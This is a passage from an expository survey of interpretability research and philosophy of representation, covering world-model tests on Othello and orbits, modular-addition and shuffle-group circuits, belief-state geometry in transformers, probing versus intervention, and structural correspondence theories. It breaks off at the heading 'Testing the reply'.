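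In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) studied what networks carry over to new tasks. They gave every Othello board a random label of 0 or 1, trained a network a little further on a small sample of games with these labels, and recorded the labels it predicted for other games. They then repeated this with new random labels. If a network generalizes from the board, it should predict the same label for two games that reach the same board, and often different labels for games that reach different boards.

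Previous training on Othello did not help the transformer. It scored 0.703 for treating identical boards alike, compared with 0.708 for a transformer that had not been trained on the game, and 0.624 for telling different boards apart, compared with 0.843. The trained networks tended to group boards that have the same legal moves. When the researchers trained a network to output the board itself, its boards were often wrong but still had the right set of legal moves. The researchers wrote that it had recovered "enough of" the board.

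This conflicts less than it seems to with a probe accuracy of 99.6%, for three reasons. First, the accuracy is for single squares, and if errors were independent, a 0.4% error rate would still leave at least one mistake on nearly a quarter of boards. Second, the networks in the 2025 experiments chose a legal move about 90% of the time, compared with 99.99% for Li and colleagues' network. Third, a probe measures what information the activations contain, whereas these experiments measure how the network uses that information when it is trained further. A network could encode the whole board and still rely mostly on which moves are legal when given a new task.

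Vafa and colleagues also trained a transformer to predict the positions of planets, which it did almost perfectly ($R^2$ above 0.9999). They then trained it further to predict the gravitational force on each planet and searched for a formula that fitted its predictions. Under Newton's law, the force depends on the two masses and the distance between them. The search returned a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none made physical sense. One depended only on the cosine of the cosine of a mass. When they gave a model the true masses, positions and velocities instead, the same procedure recovered Newton's law. It is perhaps unsurprising that a network can predict orbits without a theory of gravity, since Kepler did so before anyone had one.

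### Addition as rotation

Modular addition works like adding hours on a clock, where 9 + 5 is 2 because the count starts again after 12. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on this kind of addition, with 113 in place of 12, and found that the transformers convert addition into rotation around a circle.

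For a clock with $n$ hours, the network encodes the number $a$ as a point on a circle, in the notation of *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025):

$$E_a = \left[\cos\frac{2\pi f a}{n},\ \sin\frac{2\pi f a}{n}\right]$$

Here $f$ is a whole number, the frequency, which sets how many times the numbers wind around the circle. With 12 hours and $f = 1$, each hour is 30 degrees. The number 9 is at 270°, or (0, −1), and 5 is at 150°, or (−0.87, 0.5). To add the angles, the network can use the standard identities:

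$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta = 0 + 0.5 = 0.5$$

$$\sin(\alpha+\beta) = \sin\alpha\cos\beta + \cos\alpha\sin\beta = 0.87 + 0 = 0.87$$

The point (0.5, 0.87) is at 60°, which is the position of 2. The network then scores each possible answer $c$ by the cosine of the angle between $c$ and this point. The right answer, 2, scores 1, its neighbours 1 and 3 score 0.87, and 8, on the opposite side, scores −1.

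A lead of 0.13 is small, and on a clock with 113 hours it would shrink to about 0.0015. The networks widen the lead by adding up scores from several frequencies. With $f = 5$, neighbouring numbers are 150° apart, so 1 and 3 score −0.87 on that circle and their totals fall to 0. The right answer now has a total of 2, and the best wrong answers, 0 and 4, have 1.

The researchers confirmed this account by breaking the calculation into these frequencies and removing parts of it. The task's only variables are the two inputs and their sum. Nobody would have listed the cosine of five times an angle among them, and researchers found the circles by examining the network.

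### A dispute about shuffles

Addition is a special case of combining the elements of a group, a set of operations in which doing one after another is always equivalent to doing a single operation from the set. The 120 ways to shuffle five cards form a group. Researchers trained small networks to take two of these shuffles and name the single shuffle that has the same effect as doing both.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that these networks multiply matrices. Mathematicians can assign each shuffle $a$ a matrix $\rho(a)$ so that multiplying matrices corresponds to combining shuffles. A network could look up the matrices for both inputs, multiply them, and score each possible answer $c$ by

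$$\text{score}(c) = \operatorname{tr}\big(\rho(a)\,\rho(b)\,\rho(c)^{-1}\big)$$

The trace, $\operatorname{tr}$, is the sum of the entries on a matrix's diagonal. It is largest here when $c$ is the right answer, because the product of the three matrices is then the identity. In modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the score is twice the cosine in the clock example.

The evidence looked strong. In their main network, scores of this form for two sets of matrices accounted for 84.8% of the variance in the output. The first set contained 4-by-4 matrices, and the second contained single numbers that record whether a shuffle takes an even or odd number of swaps. The learned vectors for the shuffles could have spanned 120 dimensions but spanned only 17, with 16 for the first set and one for the second.

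Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the set-up and reached a different conclusion. They found no sign that the networks multiply matrices, apart from the single numbers that mark a shuffle as even or odd. Instead, nearly every neuron sorted the shuffles into cosets, such as the 24 shuffles that move the card in position 5 to position 2.

One example is a neuron that detects whether the card in position 5 ends up in position 1. It adds two numbers. The first is −4, −2, 0, 2 or 4, depending on whether the first shuffle sends that card to position 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5. The second is 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4, depending on which of those positions the second shuffle moves to position 1. The sum is zero only when the two positions match. For example, if the first shuffle sends the card to position 2 and the second moves position 2 to position 1, the sum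 is −2 + 2 = 0. Because the network replaces negative results with zero, it needs another neuron with the signs reversed to catch negative sums. Neurons for all 25 pairs of positions are enough to identify any shuffle.

Stander and colleagues tested this with interventions on 128 networks. Reversing the sign of one of the two numbers cut accuracy to 0%, and reversing both left it at 100%, as expected if only a zero sum matters. They also changed the networks to make negative results positive instead of replacing them with zero. This should help if neurons only need to separate zero from everything else, and the networks' loss did fall. They argue that Chughtai and colleagues' account doesn't predict this, and that counting shared cosets would produce the same pattern of output scores as the matrices.

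The two teams disagreed even though they had the same task, the same kind of network and every possible input. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, compared the two accounts by trying to turn them into proofs. They built an idealized network that follows a given explanation exactly. They calculated how far the right answer leads in the idealized network, then the most that the real network's scores could differ from the idealized ones. Wherever the lead is larger than the possible difference, the real network must be right. The share of the 14,400 pairs of shuffles for which this holds is a guaranteed minimum accuracy.

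Running the network on every input pair gives its exact accuracy, so a proof that bounds the accuracy is only interesting if it is faster. A good explanation of the network should make a faster proof possible, and a tight bound shows that the explanation left out little that matters.

For all 100 networks trained on shuffles of five cards, the best accuracy Wu and colleagues could guarantee from the coset account was 0%. They could not get a useful bound from the matrix account either, because it doesn't specify how the neurons carry out the multiplication. With their own account, they could guarantee an accuracy of 50.4% on average, in about a third of the time needed to check every pair. The bound was near 100% for roughly half the networks and 0% for most of the rest. They could see that the weights departed from their account in 45 networks, and the average bound for the other 55 was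 91.7%.

Their account combines the earlier two. The 4-by-4 matrices move five evenly spaced vectors among themselves, much as the shuffles move the five cards, and the network has at least one neuron for each pair of vectors. They prove that a neuron's response to one input fits this description exactly when it fits both the matrix and the coset descriptions. The account also explains why Chughtai and colleagues' networks learned one set of 4-by-4 matrices much more often than another of the same size. The first set needs 5 vectors and so 25 neurons, while the second needs 10 vectors and 100 neurons.

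A bound of 0% doesn't refute the coset account, because turning an informal explanation into a proof involves choices, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that theirs may have been too pessimistic. Both earlier teams had described real properties of single neurons without explaining how the neurons work together. A more worrying result is that when Wu and colleagues repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network that the coset account could not explain, the results went in the same direction. An intervention that produces the predicted result may therefore be weak evidence for an explanation if other explanations predict the same result.

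### One task, several encodings

Networks trained on the same task don't always learn the same encoding. Chughtai and colleagues found that networks differing only in their random starting weights could use different matrix representations, and different numbers of them. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) attributes the circles in addition networks to a "lottery ticket" mechanism, in which components that happen to start with favourable weights come to dominate.

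Networks can differ in their calculations as well as their components. *On the geometry and topology of representations* describes two known types of addition network, "clock" and "pizza". Clock networks add the angles, as in the example above. Pizza networks add the vectors themselves, so 9 and 5 give (0, −1) + (−0.87, 0.5) = (−0.87, −0.5). This point is at 210°, the position of 7, halfway between the two inputs. Doubling 7 gives 14, or 2 on the clock. But 1 + 1 is also 2, and adding those two vectors gives a point in the direction of 1, on the opposite side of the circle from 7. The same answer can therefore lie in two opposite directions at this stage, so a linear probe that finds the sum in a clock network would fail in a pizza network.

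How a network encodes the board also varies between games. In networks trained on Othello, researchers found a separate encoding for each square. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) reports that a network trained on Sudoku instead encodes the board by substructure, meaning the rows, columns and boxes that the rules constrain. A researcher who expected one encoding per cell, as in Othello, would have looked for the wrong structure.

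Whether two encodings count as different also depends on how much detail the description includes. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that clock and pizza networks both carry out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. Among the numbers from 0 to 11, for example, 2, 6 and 10 leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 4, but of these only 2 also leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. In both types of network, each group of neurons narrows down the answer in roughly this way, and together the groups single out one number. Described this way, the two types of network use the same algorithm, even though their activations represent the sum differently.

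## Belief states: structure calculated from the data source

For some artificial data sources, researchers can calculate how the activations should be arranged before they look at any network, because the source determines what an ideal predictor has to keep track of. The rules of a fixed task determine which variables matter, but nobody worked out from the rules of addition that a network would arrange numbers on circles.

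### Inferring a hidden state

A hidden Markov model is a random process that moves among states nobody can see and emits a visible symbol at each step. One table gives the probability of each symbol in each state, and another gives the probability of moving from one state to another.

Suppose there are two hidden states, A and B. A emits "0" with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.3, and otherwise they emit "1". After each symbol, the process stays in its current state with probability 0.9. Someone who sees only the symbols can't know the state but can calculate how likely each one is. The belief state is this probability distribution over the hidden states, given the symbols so far. ("Belief" is a technical term here and doesn't imply that a network believes anything.)

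If A and B start at 0.5 each and the first symbol is 0, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(A \mid 0) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.8}{0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.3} = \frac{0.40}{0.55} \approx 0.73$$

The process may then switch states, so the probability that the next symbol comes from A is 0.73 × 0.9 + 0.27 × 0.1, or about 0.68. The probability that this symbol is another 0 has risen from 0.55 to 0.64.

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, write both steps as one formula. Let $\eta$ be the current belief state, written as a row of probabilities, and let $T^{(x)}$ be a matrix whose entries are the probabilities of emitting symbol $x$ and moving from one given state to another. The new belief state is

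$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)} \mathbf{1}} \qquad \text{where here} \qquad T^{(0)} = \begin{bmatrix} 0.72 & 0.08 \\ 0.03 & 0.27 \end{bmatrix}$$

The numerator is (0.375, 0.175). The denominator is the sum of those two numbers, 0.55, and dividing by it gives (0.68, 0.32), as before.

The belief in A depends on the order of the symbols. It is 0.40 after 01 and 0.51 after 10, because recent symbols are better evidence about the current state.

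With two hidden states, every belief state is a point on a line from certainty about B to certainty about A. With three, it is a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state. Anyone who knows the source's two tables can calculate the point for every possible sequence. Researchers predict that a trained network's activations for those sequences will contain the same arrangement of points.

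### Why the next symbol is not enough

These networks need to keep more than the next symbol's probabilities, even though they are trained only to predict that symbol. Shai and colleagues illustrate this with a source that repeatedly emits 0, then 1, then a random bit. An observer starts reading at an unknown point in this cycle.

If the first two symbols are 01, the random bit must come next. If they are 10, the next symbol is equally likely to be the fixed 0 or the fixed 1. Either way, the next symbol is 0 with probability 0.5. If it is 0, the symbol after that must be 0 in the first case (010) and 1 in the second (100). A predictor that had treated 01 and 10 as the same could not tell these cases apart.

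Computational mechanics, a theory of optimal prediction that began with the study of chaotic systems, makes this into a general rule. It puts two histories in the same group only if they give the same probabilities for the entire future. In the notation of *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (2026), histories $x$ and $x'$ are equivalent when

$$\Pr(\text{future} \mid x) = \Pr(\text{future} \mid x')$$

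Vafa and colleagues' tests on taxi routes use a similar idea, but they compare which continuations are allowed rather than how probable they are.

Infinitely many hidden Markov models can produce the same sequences with the same probabilities, so the sequences alone don't determine which model generated them. Shai and colleagues therefore expect a network trained only on the sequences to encode beliefs over the states of a minimal generator. They also point out that the underlying theorem covers recurrent networks, which must carry all information about earlier inputs forward in one vector. A transformer can attend to earlier positions, so for transformers the prediction was a hypothesis to test.

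### A fractal in the residual stream

Their main source, Mess3, has three hidden states and three symbols. In the version they used, the process stays in its current state 90% of the time, and each state emits its own symbol 85% of the time. Each new symbol squeezes the whole triangle of beliefs into a smaller, distorted copy nearer one corner. Further symbols do the same to each copy, so the belief states form a fractal, a pattern that contains smaller versions of itself.

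Shai and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer on Mess3 sequences and recorded the 64 numbers at the end of its residual stream for every possible input. They then used linear regression to find the matrix $W$ and vector $c$ that best turn an activation $a$ into the correct belief state $b$:

$$b \approx Wa + c$$

When they plotted the results, the fractal appeared in detail.

A regression with 64 inputs might produce an impressive picture by chance, so the researchers ran several controls. When they randomly reassigned the belief states to the wrong sequences, the regression put every point near the centre of the triangle. A regression fitted to 20% of the sequences still reproduced the fractal on the other 80%. The pattern emerged gradually over training and became more accurate as the network's predictions improved.

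In Mess3, different belief states nearly always give different next-symbol probabilities, so the network could have been encoding only those probabilities. A second source emits two random bits and then a third bit that is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. Many of its 36 belief states share the same next-symbol probabilities, which makes it possible to test whether the network encodes more than those probabilities. Distances between the network's encodings of these belief states closely followed the distances between the belief states ($R^2$ = 0.95) and only loosely followed the differences in next-symbol probabilities ($R^2$ = 0.31).

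For this source, the regression failed on each layer alone, including the final one, and worked only when the researchers joined the activations from all the layers. The final layer needs only enough information to predict the next symbol, so the network can drop other distinctions before that layer. A researcher who examined one layer at a time would have concluded that the network didn't represent the belief states.

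The theory concerns which histories a predictor must distinguish, and it doesn't require a linear encoding. Shai and colleagues mention a transformer with hand-picked weights that predicts the two-random-bits source perfectly without one. The linear encoding of belief states in trained networks is therefore an experimental finding, and it seems to extend to more unusual sources. *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations* (2025) reports that transformers and LSTMs learned the geometry predicted by a source's minimal quantum description, and that this geometry fitted their activations better than a conventional approximation did. Untrained networks did not show this geometry.

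### Does the network use it?

Shai and colleagues did not intervene on the directions they found. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) did so on the same Mess3 network in *Pretty Linear Liars*. Ordinary regression recovered the belief states almost perfectly, but moving the activations along the regression's directions barely changed the output.

They trace the problem to how regression assigns weights. Along each main direction of variation in the activations, the weight is

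$$w = \frac{\text{covariance with the belief}}{\text{variance of the activations} + \lambda/n}$$

where $n$ is the number of examples and $\lambda$ is an optional penalty on large weights. In ordinary regression $\lambda$ is zero. A direction along which the activations hardly vary can then receive an enormous weight, even if it is only faintly related to the belief. In the Mess3 network, one direction with a variance of about $10^{-18}$ held 91.5% of the probe's squared weight.

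With a suitable penalty, interventions changed the output mostly as predicted from the beliefs, and the mean squared error after intervention fell from 0.214 to 0.002. Decoding got worse. Its error rose from about 0.0001 to 0.004, and the recovered fractal was visibly distorted. Emneby and colleagues chose the penalty that gave the best interventions, which helps explain the improvement. But each candidate probe was fitted only to decode beliefs, and the chosen one was fairly close to directions that a separate method had found by optimizing interventions directly. The network seems to use something like the belief state, though the sharpest picture of the fractal comes partly from directions the network doesn't use.

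Decoding can also succeed before a network has learned anything. In *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, Abdullah X (2026) trained small transformers on sources with four hidden states and six symbols. At medium difficulty, a probe on the trained network had an average error of 0.0246, compared with 0.0247 for an untrained network and 0.0114 for a probe given just the last four symbols. In these sources, a few recent symbols are enough to estimate the belief state well, so a probe will succeed on almost any network that preserves them. This objection is weaker for Mess3, where the fractal formed during training, but each new source needs its own comparison with an untrained network.

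### How attention constrains the update

Bayes' rule takes one symbol at a time and uses each result to calculate the next. An attention layer instead handles all the earlier positions at once and adds up what it takes from them. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, asked how a transformer deals with this mismatch. They trained one-layer transformers on several versions of Mess3 and found that attention computes an approximation in which every symbol contributes separately:

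$$r = \pi + \sum_{s=1}^{d} \left( \pi\, T^{|z_s}\, T^{\,d-s} - \pi \right)$$

Here $\pi$ is the belief before any symbols, $d$ is the current position and $z_s$ is the symbol at position $s$. The matrix $T^{|z_s}$ updates the belief using only that symbol, and $T^{\,d-s}$ reduces that symbol's influence over the steps since then.

The approximation can be checked on the source with states A and B, where a symbol's influence shrinks by a factor of 0.8 at each step. After 01, adding the two symbols' separate contributions gives a belief in A of 0.42, close to the exact 0.40. But after four 0s in a row, the sum is 1.04 instead of the exact 0.84, and a probability can't exceed 1. The sum is too high because adding the contributions counts each 0 as if it were the first evidence for A.

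A later step therefore has to correct the total. In the Mess3 networks, the activations just after attention formed a different fractal, which matched the formula only for a middle range of settings. The small network that follows attention then transformed this fractal into the correct belief geometry.

The theory also predicts how much attention each earlier symbol should get. If $x$ is the probability of moving to each of the other two states, the weight on a symbol $n$ steps back should fall as $(1-3x)^n$. For $x = 0.15$, the factors are 0.55, 0.30 and 0.17 at one, two and three steps back. The trained network's attention followed this pattern closely.

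When $x$ is above one third, $1-3x$ is negative. The process is then so likely to leave its state that a symbol can be evidence against a state one step later and for it two steps later. Attention weights can't be negative, so a single attention head can't reproduce this change of sign. Networks with one head learned an incomplete geometry and made worse predictions, and adding a second head corrected both problems. This is better evidence than another successful probe, because Piotrowski and colleagues derived the failure and its fix from the data source and the architecture.

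### Several hidden processes at once

Real text presumably depends on many hidden variables, and the joint belief state grows quickly as variables are added. Describing a belief state over three hidden states takes two numbers, since the third probability follows from the others. Five separate three-state processes have 243 joint states, so their joint belief state takes 242 numbers. A network that tracked each process individually would need only 10.

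Tracking the processes separately loses no information if they are conditionally independent, which means each symbol updates the belief about each process without linking it to the others. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, built such a source from three Mess3 processes and two more complicated ones. They combined the five outputs at each step into one of 432 tokens and numbered the tokens arbitrarily, so a token's number did not show that it had parts.

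The transformers still learned to represent the parts separately. After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variance in the activations, compared with the 10 that the factored encoding would have needed and the 135 for the joint encoding. The two main directions for each process were nearly at right angles to those for the others. The same division was already visible in the vectors the network had learned for individual tokens, before any attention.

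The researchers then replaced some tokens with random ones. This links the five processes, because any evidence that a token is genuine makes it more informative about all of them. Separate beliefs about each process can't represent these links, so the factored encoding makes predictions worse. The networks still compressed their representations to about 10 dimensions early in training. When there was a lot of noise, they later used more dimensions and recovered the lost information. Recurrent networks also tended to factor, though larger ones did so less cleanly.

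These experiments come closer than Mess3 to structured content, because the encoding has separate parts that the researchers derived from the data source. But the arrangement is simple, because each process keeps its own directions throughout, whereas the same noun can be the subject of one sentence and the object of another.

### Language models on artificial sequences

Researchers can prompt a language model trained on human text with sequences from a source they control. In *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026) prompted 12 language models with symbols from 75 hidden Markov models. The language models had to infer each source's probabilities from the prompt, and their predictions usually approached the best possible ones as the sequence got longer.

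Dai and colleagues could decode the belief states in Qwen3-1.7B and change the model's predictions by replacing them. For sources that needed a long memory, replacement failed in the earliest layers, even though decoding already worked well there. In OLMo-2-1B, replacement failed altogether, even when they replaced the entire activation. Of the approximate methods they compared, a predictor that uses only the last few symbols and learns how to weigh them best matched the models' behaviour. They conclude that language models approximate the ideal calculation.

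Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, gave Llama-3.2 lists of numbers drawn from a normal distribution. As they varied the mean, the activations traced a curve. Moving an activation in a straight line from the region for a mean of 300 towards the region for 700 shifted the predicted mean but also made the predicted spread much too wide. Moving it along the curve kept the spread closer to the correct value.

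### The missing generator for human text

All these predictions start from a known generator, and nobody knows one for human text. In principle, a hidden Markov model with infinitely many states can produce any distribution over token sequences, so the theory applies to English too. But without the generator's states and probabilities, researchers can't calculate the belief state for a given sentence, so they have no predicted geometry to compare with the activations.

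Some difficulties would remain even if the generator were known. Shai and colleagues expect a belief state for natural language to need more dimensions than the residual stream has. A model would therefore have to compress it, and they leave open which distinctions would be lost. *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) adds that the theory doesn't predict how a network will generalize to sequences held out of its training data.

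One way around the problem is to add a known variable to otherwise natural text. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) used a language model to generate 400,000 short documents, adding one of eight vectors to the model's activations at each token. A hidden Markov chain determined which vector was added, and its states formed a ring in which it could move only to a neighbouring state. A new transformer trained on these documents encoded the belief about the current state with an $R^2$ of 0.49. A control model, trained on text in which the state could jump anywhere, reached 0.41 on the same documents. Most of the score therefore came from recognizing the current state, and a smaller part came from learning how the states follow one another.

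The new transformer's average activations for the eight states also contained a ring, and the true order fitted better than any of the other 2,519 possible orders. Jerpelea ran no interventions on this transformer. The experiment shows that a transformer can pick up a hidden variable from messy text, but the generator is known only for the variable that Jerpelea added.

In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) instead searched Gemma-2-9B for groups of directions whose activations fill a triangle or a similar shape with more corners. Such a shape could arise without any belief state if each direction responded to a different kind of text. Levinson therefore checked whether a point's position in the shape predicted the next token better than any single direction did. Five of the 13 candidates passed at least one version of this test. One of the five, whose corners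 seemed to correspond to first, second and third person, also scored highest when Levinson tried to steer the model's text towards a chosen corner. But its score was only 0.419, compared with 0.358 for a control group of randomly chosen directions. Levinson also had no correct belief state to check the shape against.

In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) judged their probes against the model's own answers. After each sentence of a story, they asked a language model to rate from 0 to 10 how happy, sad, angry, surprising, fearful or disgusting the story was. Linear probes could predict the ratings from activations recorded before the question, and intervening on the activations shifted the ratings. This is good evidence that the model represents something about a story's mood. But the researchers chose the six emotions, and the "beliefs" are whatever ratings the model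 gives, so a probe that reproduced a wrong rating would count as correct.

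## Content given by relations among states

Researchers can study where a network's activations lie relative to one another even without a known generator or a complete list of variables. Suppose the activations for colour words are close together when the colours look alike and far apart when they look different. Researchers might then say that the activations represent colours, even if nobody knows what any single number in them stands for. Researchers studying belief states also compared arrangements, but they could calculate the right arrangement from the data source. For colours, researchers have to get it elsewhere, such as from people's judgements.

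### From maps to activations

Philosophers call this kind of match a structural correspondence. Artiga (2026), in *Understanding Structural Representations*, uses a definition from Nicholas Shea. Take a set of internal states $v$ with a relation $V$ between them, and a set of things in the world $h$ with a relation $H$. The two sets correspond if some function $f$ maps the states onto the things so that, for every pair,

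$$V(v_i, v_j) \iff H\big(f(v_i), f(v_j)\big)$$

On a map with a scale of 1 to 10 million, $V$ could be "is within 5 cm of" and $H$ could be "is within 500 km of". The two relations don't have to be of the same kind. On a weather map, the spacing between isobars (lines joining places with equal air pressure) corresponds to how steeply the pressure changes. Similarly, distances between activations could correspond to differences in colour, even though nothing in the network is coloured.

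In 1996, the philosopher Robert Cummins based a theory of mental representation on isomorphism, an exact two-way correspondence. Suppose a toy car steers through a maze by following a slot cut into a card. On Cummins's view, the card represents any maze that has the same shape as the slot, whatever the car does with it. If someone puts the car in a maze of a different shape, it crashes because the card's content doesn't match its target, the maze the car is using the card to steer through. Separating content from target gives Cummins an account of error, which the covariation theory lacked.

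Paul Churchland applied similar ideas to neural networks. At first he gave each neuron its own meaning. Three neurons responding to three ranges of wavelength, for example, would represent a colour as a point in a space with three axes. Fodor and Ernie Lepore objected that two networks, or two brains, don't share the same axes, so this account couldn't explain how they could have the same content. In 1998, Churchland replied that content depends on where an activation lies relative to other activations, which makes the axes irrelevant. He averaged the activations for each category to get a prototype and took the distances between prototypes to reflect how alike the categories are. His later book *Plato's Camera* describes whole populations of neurons as high-dimensional maps of domains such as faces.

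In *Notes towards a structuralist theory of mental representation*, O'Brien and Opie (2004) relaxed the requirement of isomorphism so that only some states and some of their relations have to correspond. They suggested that this partial resemblance between a network's activations and its task domain may be what enables the network to do its task.

Townsend (2023), in *Representation in Neural Networks*, tested these ideas on a wide range of small networks. Networks that categorized colours from measurements of reflected light consistently arranged the colours in a way that matched human colour judgements. For faces, the arrangement varied between networks and didn't always match people's sense of which faces are alike. A network could still categorize faces accurately without a consistent arrangement, so it doesn't need to mirror the similarities people see in a domain to do well at a task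 in that domain.

### Comparing tables of distances

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) is a standard way to measure such a match. Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and colleagues introduced it in neuroscience in 2008. For each of two systems, the researcher makes a table of the distances between every pair of items, then calculates the correlation between the two tables.

Suppose a network's activations are (0, 0) for blue, (0, 3) for purple and (4, 0) for yellow, and people have rated how different each pair of colours looks on a scale from 0 to 10:

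| Pair | Distance in the network | Rated difference |
|---|---|---|
| Blue and purple | 3 | 1 |
| Blue and yellow | 4 | 8 |
| Purple and yellow | 5 | 9 |

The averages are 4 and 6. The distances differ from their average by −1, 0 and 1, and the ratings from theirs by −5, 2 and 3, so the correlation is

$$r = \frac{(-1)(-5) + (0)(2) + (1)(3)}{\sqrt{2}\,\sqrt{38}} \approx 0.92$$

With only three pairs, a correlation this high could easily be luck, and real studies use many more items. A second network with 500 numbers per colour would also produce a table of three distances, so RSA can compare the two networks without matching their axes. Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell used this kind of comparison on colour networks in 2000, and Churchland used their results to answer Fodor and Lepore.

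In a 2021 experiment, Mostafa Abdou and colleagues compared activations for colour terms in BERT and two related models with a standard three-dimensional colour scale. They found a modest but statistically significant correspondence. Williams (2025) discusses the experiment in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*

Churchland's reply didn't satisfy his critics. In *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, Fodor and Lepore (1999) point out that any two things are similar in some respect, and that it can matter which respect. A landscape with a tiger in it may look much like the same landscape without one. The distance between two activations combines their differences along every dimension, so they can be very close and still differ in the one respect that determines the output.

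### Parse trees and circles

RSA usually takes the distances as it finds them. The structural probe, which John Hewitt and Christopher Manning introduced in 2019, first searches for a linear map under which the distances between a sentence's words match their distances in a parse tree. A parse tree of this kind links each word to the word it depends on, and the distance between two words is the number of links on the path between them. If $h_i$ and $h_j$ are the activations for two words, the probe calculates

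$$d_B(h_i, h_j)^2 = \lVert B(h_i - h_j) \rVert^2$$

and training adjusts the matrix $B$, which is the same for all sentences, until these squared distances are as close as possible to the tree distances.

In "dogs chase cats", each noun is one link from the verb and two links from the other noun. If $B$ sends "chase" to (0, 0), "dogs" to (1, 0) and "cats" to (0, 1), the squared distances are 1, 1 and 2, exactly as in the tree. Squaring makes this possible for any tree, because each link can have its own direction at right angles to the others.

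Hewitt and Manning rebuilt trees from the predicted distances and counted how many links were correct. The best layer of the larger BERT model got 82.5% right and ELMo got 77.0%. Linking every word to the next one would get 48.9%. A probe on ELMo's basic word vectors, after they had passed through a layer with random weights, got 59.8%. The freedom to choose $B$ therefore explains only part of the result. These distances don't show who is chasing whom, since they are the same for "dogs chase cats" and "cats chase dogs".

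In 2024, Joshua Engels and colleagues searched for shapes without choosing the domain first. They used sparse autoencoders, which rewrite each activation as a sum of a few vectors from a large learned dictionary. They grouped similar dictionary vectors and looked for groups whose activations formed a shape that couldn't be split into independent one-dimensional features. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, they found the days of the week and the months of the year arranged in order around circles. They also asked Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. Moving an activation to another day's place on the circle shifted the model's answer accordingly.

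Seven evenly spaced points on a circle can be rotated into seven positions and reflected in each, so 14 ways of assigning the days would fit equally well. Researchers can tell which point is Monday only because they know which word each activation came from.

### Scrambling a classifier's neurons

In a less regular arrangement, each part might be identifiable from its relations to the others. Lässig (2025), in *Unambiguous Representations in Neural Networks*, tested this on networks that classify images of handwritten digits. Each network had 784 input neurons (one per pixel), two hidden layers of 50 neurons each, and an output neuron for each of the ten digits. Lässig shuffled the output neurons and tried to work out which digit each one stood for, using only their relations to one another.

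Each output neuron has 50 incoming weights, and Lässig measured how similar two neurons are by the angle between their lists of weights. Comparing every pair gives a 10-by-10 table for each network. Lässig made a reference table by averaging the tables of five networks whose neurons were in a known order. For each of ten test networks, a program tried all 3,628,800 possible orders of the output neurons and chose the one whose table was closest to the reference.

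For networks trained in the standard way, this identified 38% of the neurons correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. For networks trained with dropout, which switches off some neurons at random during training (here 20% of those in the hidden layers), it identified all of them. For untrained networks, the figure was 12%. A separate decoder, trained on the tables of 800 networks, reached about 25% for standard training and 75% for dropout. It did much worse when given only one neuron's similarities to the others, without the others' similarities to each other.

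Lässig also repeated the matching with fewer neurons. With two, the matching did no better than chance, because their table contains only one similarity and swapping the neurons doesn't change it. The advantage over chance grew with every neuron added.

The perfect score is impressive, but the method relies on five networks that a person had already labelled. A table by itself can show that a neuron has the same place in its network as the neurons for 7 have in the reference networks, but not that it stands for 7. Lässig replies that the decoders discover a structure the networks share, whereas the conventions for reading an image file are arbitrary. That seems right, but the labels still have to come from outside that structure.

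The 38% figure is also a problem for the idea that relations of this kind fix content. The standard networks classified digits almost exactly as well as the dropout networks. If the similarities between neurons determined what they stand for, the neuron for 7 would have a much less definite content in a standard network than in a dropout network, although it does the same job in both. It is more natural to say that the neuron stands for 7 because training rewarded it for responding to 7s.

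### Newman's objection

A more basic objection dates from 1928, when the mathematician Max Newman criticized Bertrand Russell's view that we can know only the structure of the external world. Newman wrote that any collection of things can be organized to have a given structure, "provided there are the right number of them" (quoted in *Structural Representation Claims, Newman's Objection and the Glub Lemma*, 2013).

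The definition of structural correspondence allows any relation, including one that is only a list of pairs. A researcher can therefore make a network's activations for any seven nouns correspond perfectly to the days of the week. The researcher labels the first activation Monday, the second Tuesday and so on, then defines a relation that holds between each activation and the next, and between the last and the first.

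One response is to restrict which relations count. Kleiner argues in *The Newman Problem of Consciousness Science* that the problem disappears in that field if researchers define structure in the right way. In RSA, the researcher restricts the relations by choosing a measure of distance before looking at the activations, so a good match is no longer guaranteed. But the researcher still has to explain why this measure is relevant to the network, and the same distances might also match an unrelated domain.

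Many philosophers therefore hold that a correspondence gives internal states their content only if the system uses it. Williams, drawing on Shea, divides this into two tests. The first, causal sensitivity, requires that the relation between the internal states affect later processing. Slight differences in colour among a person's neurons might happen to match something in the world, but the match would fail this test because nothing in the brain responds to those differences. The second, success relevance, requires that the correspondence help explain why the system does well at its task. Distances between states in a frog's brain might match distances between asteroids in a far-off galaxy, but the match would fail this test because it wouldn't help explain anything the frog does well.

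### Testing the reply

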